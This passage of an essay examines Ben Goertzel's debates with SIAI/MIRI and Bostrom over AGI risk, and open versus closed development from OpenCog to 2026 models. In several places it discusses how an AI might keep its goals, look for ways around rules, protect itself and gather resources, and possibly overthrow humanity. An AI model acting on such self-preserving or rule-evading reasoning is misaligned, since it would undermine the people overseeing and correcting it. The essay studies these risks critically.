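The fourth step also fits badly with open source, because if humanity decided to pause, anyone who disagreed would already have the code. Goertzel wrote in the same 2010 post that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so a pause does not seem to be a real option under his plan.

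### What Muehlhauser conceded

The dialogue with Muehlhauser ran from January to May 2012. By then Michael Anissimov, a long-time SIAI staff member, had promised Goertzel a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but had not produced one. Goertzel asked SIAI to repudiate the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition.

Muehlhauser said he shared the frustration. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at SIAI, but that nobody had published an argument for it that he found clear and formal enough. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. His statement supports Goertzel's complaint about how SIAI had presented its case, but it doesn't show that the Scary Idea is false.

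They also discussed whether a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. Goertzel's example was turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), he addressed Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate goal can be. Goertzel replied that what matters is which combinations are likely in practice. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", that intelligence and goals are closely linked in the real world, and he expected a superintelligence with a stupid goal to drift towards a better one. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this.

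Muehlhauser could not see why the machine would change its goal. He argued that a machine that plans to achieve a goal has a reason to keep it, because dropping the goal would make achieving it less likely. For the same reason, it would look for ways around any rules that hindered it. Goertzel answered that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so other processes would partly drive any real system, and its goals would shift as it interacted with the world.

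If an AGI's goals can drift, however, so can its good ones. By 2015 Goertzel tended to agree that an AGI given human-friendly goals and left free to rewrite itself would probably stop pursuing them eventually. He differed from Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly in doubting that this would end the human race. His concession raises a problem for the paper he wrote with Pitt three years earlier, which relied on stable goals as one of its nine methods.

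Goertzel closed the dialogue by saying that both sides had strong intuitions but weak arguments. In his view, SIAI could show only that superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could show only that OpenCog might plausibly work and turn out benevolent. He added that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's project requires an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria.

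That is a fair description of how societies behave, but a poor rule for a project that could kill people who never agreed to it. The opposite rule, that uncertainty about a terrible outcome is enough to justify action, doesn't work either. In the 2010 LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that it would also require people to guard against murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners.

### If one careless builder is enough

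Another comment in that discussion connected the Scary Idea with open source. Suppose researchers create an AGI that is not yet very intelligent but can improve rapidly, and they publish its code or let someone steal it. Each time the AGI designs a successor, it can take time to check that the successor shares its values. A single AGI developed in secret can check slowly, because an asteroid strike or a nuclear war is unlikely in the meantime. If several AGIs are improving at once, the one that checks least gets ahead. Alexander later used the example of Dr. Amoral to make much the same argument about human developers.

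More builders can mean more danger even if nobody is racing. Suppose, for illustration, that each team with the code has a 2 per cent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and that the teams' chances are independent. With one team, the total risk is 2 per cent. With fifty teams, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. To bring the total down to 2 per cent again, the advice and criticism that openness attracts would have to cut each team's risk to about 0.04 per cent.

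The calculation changes greatly if people can correct mistakes. When an AGI goes wrong slowly, its builders can switch it off, other teams can learn from the failure, and outsiders who know the code can help repair it. Goertzel also guessed in 2015 that open source would lead to several AGIs that balanced one another, which would prevent disasters better than a single project could.

The dispute about openness therefore depends mostly on how fast takeoff happens. Whether anyone should build AGI at all depends more on how likely a carefully raised AGI is to harm people. Goertzel heard the claim about random minds most often, but it matters least.

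Goertzel and Bostrom partly agreed about the speed of AI progress. In 2010 Goertzel predicted gradual progress up to the level of a highly intelligent human. For the period after that, he sided with Bostrom in 2015 and expected superintelligence within years rather than decades. He thought the gap between human-level AGI and a world-transforming Singularity would be significantly less than sixteen years. On that timeline, people would have to learn most of what they needed before human-level AGI arrived, and once one was public they would not have long to deal with a careless team.

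Having several AGIs might also make matters worse. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their final goals. Goertzel granted in 2012 that this seemed to hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but he doubted that the future would look like that. Open code, however, makes such a population more likely. By 2015 he was arguing that even competition might favour AIs that didn't mind being replaced by more powerful successors of a quite different kind, but that prospect is hardly more reassuring for humans.

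One LessWrong commenter proposed a compromise that resembles Goertzel's plan. A careful team would build AGIs of limited intelligence, prevent them from improving themselves, and use them to help design a provably Friendly AI. The commenter thought this was safer than refusing to build any AGI without a proof, as long as the team stayed about a year ahead of reckless rivals, which an open project could not do.

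### How much secrecy did the Institute want?

Goertzel and Pitt described SIAI as preferring closed development, but the Institute's own statements vary. In July 2001 someone on a mailing list asked why SIAI had no open-source project. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: question for the singularity institute people* (2001) that the Institute might try to open-source the development of tools. Later, while still called the Singularity Institute, it decided case by case whether to publish its research and was willing to discuss low-risk questions in public.

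In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a random project that was about to destroy the world and giving it results that would make its AI safe. Safe AI didn't have to come from "MIRI's basement", but its developers would need to have been far more concerned about safety from the beginning than AI projects then were. If he was right, publishing safety research does little to help careless developers build safe AI, and publishing a working design could do great harm.

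On 22 November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* that the Institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside MIRI unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

Of the several reasons Soares gave, the closest to the dispute with Goertzel was that ideas about making AI safe might also help people make it more powerful, and nobody could easily tell in advance which ideas would. He contrasted interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the possible error in a calculation but doesn't make computers any faster, with probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might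 do harm if they were like probability theory. It could take years to find out which they were.

He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas they feared might be dangerous, and that they thought more freely in closed retreats. His more ordinary reasons were that explaining half-finished work takes time and that few outsiders had found MIRI's early results useful. He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

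OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that it was useful for a research organisation to try withholding its research, if only to show others what happened. MIRI was withholding safety research, a much smaller step than building an AGI in secret. But the policy made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in that research, the danger Hibbard had warned of when he argued for publishing any proof of friendliness.

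Bostrom came closer to proposing secret development. Goertzel's 2015 review quotes Bostrom as saying that an international project to build safe superintelligence would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise". Its scientists might have to live in isolation, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel called this attitude "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small, exceptionally rational group can be trusted with the problem. Bostrom had said that the project might in principle employ a single scientist, and Goertzel asked whether that person would be Yudkowsky. Goertzel also quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the plan "the highway to tyranny" and predicted that people with guns and money would control the chosen few.

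Goertzel also thought the plan was unrealistic because he doubted that governments could regulate AGI and because companies such as Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM were already driving progress in AI.

### The same argument in 2015 and 2025

Goertzel's main criticism of *Superintelligence* was the same one he had made of SIAI. He thought Bostrom showed that disaster was possible and then wrote as though it were likely. In one chapter, Bostrom asks whether doom is the default outcome, and Goertzel summarised his answer as "maybe".

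Bostrom had also described how an AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Goertzel took this as a problem for AIs that maximise a simple, explicit goal, and thought an AI that absorbed values by living with people might avoid it. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of "open-ended intelligence", in which an intelligent system keeps revising its goals as it develops. But he described OpenCog as "far more goal-driven than any human being", even if he expected its goals only to guide it. His own system was closer to the kind of AI that worried Bostrom than his reply suggests.

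In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their warning covers any group that builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*. Goertzel responded on 1 October in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, saying his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. He repeated that people will not build random minds and accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible.

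A reader pointed out below the article that they had not said this, since their warning covered only current techniques. Goertzel himself doesn't expect larger versions of today's language models to become AGI, and he is building a system called Hyperon on different principles. Both sides could therefore be right about the machines they have in mind. A reviewer in Lawfare wrote that the book's case depended on three questions it had not settled: how hard it is to align AI with human interests, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

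Goertzel's case for openness had become more political by 2025. He argued that AGI is less likely to end up with narrow, destructive goals when thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. He feared that alarm about extinction would drive development underground, leaving it to the least scrupulous people, or lead to regulations that gave a small elite control.

He also had evidence that was not available in 2010. Developers can train large language models to behave differently, which he took as a hint that machines can learn human values. This is encouraging, but a model can behave well in ordinary use without having values that would survive a great increase in its power.

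## Has open development done what Goertzel expected?

Goertzel expected an open project to draw on talented people all over the world and to build a better and safer AGI as a result. Eighteen years after OpenCog's release, nobody has built an AGI with it, and small paid teams have done most of the work.

### OpenCog after the Singularity Institute

After SIAI's funding, much of OpenCog's money came from Hong Kong. In his curriculum vitae, Goertzel lists three Hong Kong government grants that Novamente shared with Hong Kong Polytechnic University between 2010 and 2016. Each grant paid six or seven programmers. The programmers used OpenCog to control video-game characters, then toy robots, then virtual agents that could talk with people. The encyclopedia entry "OpenCog" also lists the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation and Hanson Robotics among the project's funders. Hanson makes the humanoid robot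 Sophia, and Goertzel was its chief scientist from 2014 to 2019.

According to the same entry, more than 50 companies use OpenCog, including Huawei and Cisco. The figure comes from a 2017 news story about a sale of digital tokens by SingularityNET, a later Goertzel venture, and the entry doesn't explain what the companies did with the software. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) more modestly mentions "a few practical applications". One was Grace, a robot for elderly care, which used OpenCog for some of its memory and grasp of meaning, and neural networks for other parts of the conversation.

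In that paper Goertzel admitted that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community, though a few brilliant developers had joined. He blamed software that was never easy to use, a lack of exciting demonstrations for newcomers, and the unpopularity of AGI as a goal. Louie had made much the same complaint in 2011. Without many contributors, OpenCog couldn't test Goertzel's claim that a large community would build better AGI.

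### Starting again with Hyperon

OpenCog also struggled with large problems. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, to combine logical reasoning with learning from raw data. The combination was inefficient because OpenCog ran much more slowly than neural-network software. Around 2020 several developers considered rebuilding the system almost from scratch, which led to OpenCog Hyperon.

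Hyperon keeps AtomSpace, OpenCog's store of knowledge, and adds a programming language called MeTTa. If AtomSpace contains "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot", a MeTTa program can search for anything that fits the pattern "$x is a robot" and find Sophia. MeTTa programs are also stored in AtomSpace, so one program can find and rewrite another. The developers hope that Hyperon will eventually improve its own code this way.

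In October 2023, Goertzel and his colleagues described Hyperon as "pre-alpha", an early stage of development, and wrote that it lacked many aspects of intelligence found in an ordinary one-year-old child. They still thought people had an extraordinary opportunity to reach human-level AGI within three to ten years. At the 2025 Web Summit in Lisbon, the ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, announced a version of Hyperon called Alpha 1. Goertzel said that AtomSpace and MeTTa were now extremely fast and scalable, but the Alliance published no measurements with the announcement. It promised that later modules would bring the same speed to denser workloads.

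Goertzel gave a franker account in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, just after the AGI-26 conference in 2026. His team's OmegaClaw agents join a large language model to an AtomSpace, which gives them a longer memory and some ability to reason. He called them "not yet an AGI". He wants groups of these agents to take one mechanism at a time from his research papers, write the code for it, test whether it helps, and keep or reject it. When he and his colleagues planned this, they realised they didn't yet have the tests. He hoped each improvement would make the next one easier, but acknowledged that this "remains to be demonstrated".

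The team has therefore shown working infrastructure and some applications, but not the general intelligence that cognitive synergy is supposed to produce. Goertzel's forecasts have also moved. His 2014 book was called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. In 2026 he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that human-level AGI could arrive in 12 to 18 months, or could easily take three or four years. He could fairly answer that the book's title included a condition, and that OpenCog never had the money to meet it.

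### From open code to shared control

Goertzel saw early that a company that started open might not stay open. Around 2016, he recommended OpenAI on his website but warned that it had made no long-term commitment to open and transparent development.

He was right. OpenAI (2024) published an email in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk that, as the organisation got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Sutskever wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup". By March 2023 OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, and Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever had pointed to the potential dangers of AI.

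Goertzel blamed money, writing in 2026 that once OpenAI set up a "capped profit" company, its nonprofit had "no money and no teeth". OpenAI's own history partly supports him. Its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

That cost also weakens the case for open code. If an AGI needs a data centre, outsiders who have its code can look for flaws, but they can't run it at full scale, retrain it, or make the data centre's owner change how it behaves.

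Goertzel's answer is decentralisation: he wants AGI to run on many computers with different owners, so that no single company or government controls it. He had considered this in the 1990s while working on Webmind, and in 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a platform for AI services. It uses a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and that no single owner can rewrite. SingularityNET and its ASI Alliance partners, Fetch.ai and CUDOS, are now building ASI:Chain, a network on which AI programs are meant to run and cooperate. Participants could pool their computing power and see from the record who changed what. At the time of AGI-26, ASI:Chain was still a test network for developers.

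Spreading the computers among many owners doesn't automatically give those owners a say, because a small group that writes nearly all the code still makes many of the decisions. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that a few developers had built Hyperon in a "somewhat insular manner". If decentralisation succeeded, it would create a different problem, because no single owner could switch the network off.

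Goertzel has a commercial interest in this argument. He leads SingularityNET, and he and several of his co-authors are involved in TrueAGI, a company that wants to sell Hyperon-based AI to businesses. In the 2026 article he also sought investors and staff for OpenBGI, a new organisation. A foundation would hold the open-source code and protect the mission, while OpenBGI Labs would run the commercial side.

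This looks much like the arrangement he criticised at OpenAI. He promised that the foundation's control would be irrevocable but didn't explain what would make it so. He did write that people shouldn't trust any one party with the first AGI, "including my own sweet self".

### Closed models lead, but not by much

Companies that keep their weights private have built the most capable models. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed them by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expected open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", but warned that a single number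 doesn't show differences between particular abilities.

A four-month lag is short, so a developer can publish its weights and still stay near the front. The lag is weaker evidence for the open approach that Goertzel and Pitt described, because a company can train a model in private and publish only the finished weights. Outsiders can then use and adapt the model, but they had no part in building it.

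Some people think a closed company has already reached Goertzel's goal. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there". The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs according to his curriculum vitae, examined that statement and a similar one by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Astra has nonetheless done impressively well on ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. It scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

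A few months earlier, Goertzel had written that making language models larger was bringing much smaller gains. Astra's scores don't show how much of its ability came from size and how much from new methods. Either way, closed companies had not run out of ways to improve their models.

### What outsiders can do with open weights

The argument that many readers will find the mistakes suited OpenCog better than it suits large language models. A programmer who finds the statement "knives are toys" in OpenCog's AtomSpace can delete it and look for conclusions that the system drew from it. What a large language model learned about knives is spread across billions of numbers that also affect its answers on other subjects, so there is no single statement to delete. Thousands of people could look through those numbers without noticing anything wrong.

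Outsiders can still find the mistake by asking the model about knives. The usual repair is further training, which may change other behaviour too. If the developer has published only the weights, outsiders also can't search the training data for the source of the mistake.

Even so, open weights let researchers do much that a closed model doesn't. They can keep an unchanged copy and repeat one another's experiments on it, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it offers only online. They can measure activity inside the network while it answers a question, switch parts of it off, or retrain it and compare the results. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), open weights make it easier to adapt models and work together, but also let users remove the safeguards.

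Goertzel's own systems now have the same weakness, since OmegaClaw depends on a large language model. He wants to gradually move control from the language model to AtomSpace, whose contents are easier to inspect. In 2023 he suggested that Hyperon could consult a language model about ethics, but that PLN, OpenCog's reasoning system, should check the answers because people can manipulate language models into giving bad ones.

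### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to offer it to the public. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help defenders secure important software.

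Most outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for what the model could do. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and objected that "you can't evaluate it yourself". Goertzel (2026), in *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, suspected a mix of sincere concern and shrewd marketing. He recalled that OpenAI had worried publicly in 2019 that GPT-2 might be too dangerous to release, but later released it.

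Some independent testers did get access. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Outsiders can therefore inspect a model without its being published, at least when the company cooperates. Goertzel and Pitt had left this middle course unexplored.

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos had made a real leap in exploiting software flaws, putting it about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. Participants in Project Glasswing had reported many more flaws, but spending on the search had also surged, according to a summary of the review on jc-aiwiki.

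Epoch AI concluded that the danger was not just marketing and that holding the model back gave defenders a head start. This supports those who want to keep dangerous systems private. The case is relevant to the misuse that worried Goertzel most in 2010, but not to the Scary Idea.

How long a head start lasts depends on how quickly open models catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear in late 2026. If Mythos Preview was an unusual leap and open models follow the older trend, they might need another seven months, until about the middle of 2027. Either delay gives defenders useful time, but much less than the decades that nuclear secrecy provided.

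Goertzel's side can point out that the delay was short and that one company chose who would get the model first. Large firms could use it to protect themselves while everyone else waited.

He found another argument in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a related model that passes sensitive requests to a weaker one. By his account, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it within days, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company took it offline for everyone. Goertzel saw this as close to a controlled demonstration that nobody can effectively lock down advanced AI. The episode is better evidence for his worry about central control, since a single order cut off every user. But the order worked, at least at first, and no government could have withdrawn Fable 5 so quickly if people had already downloaded its weights.
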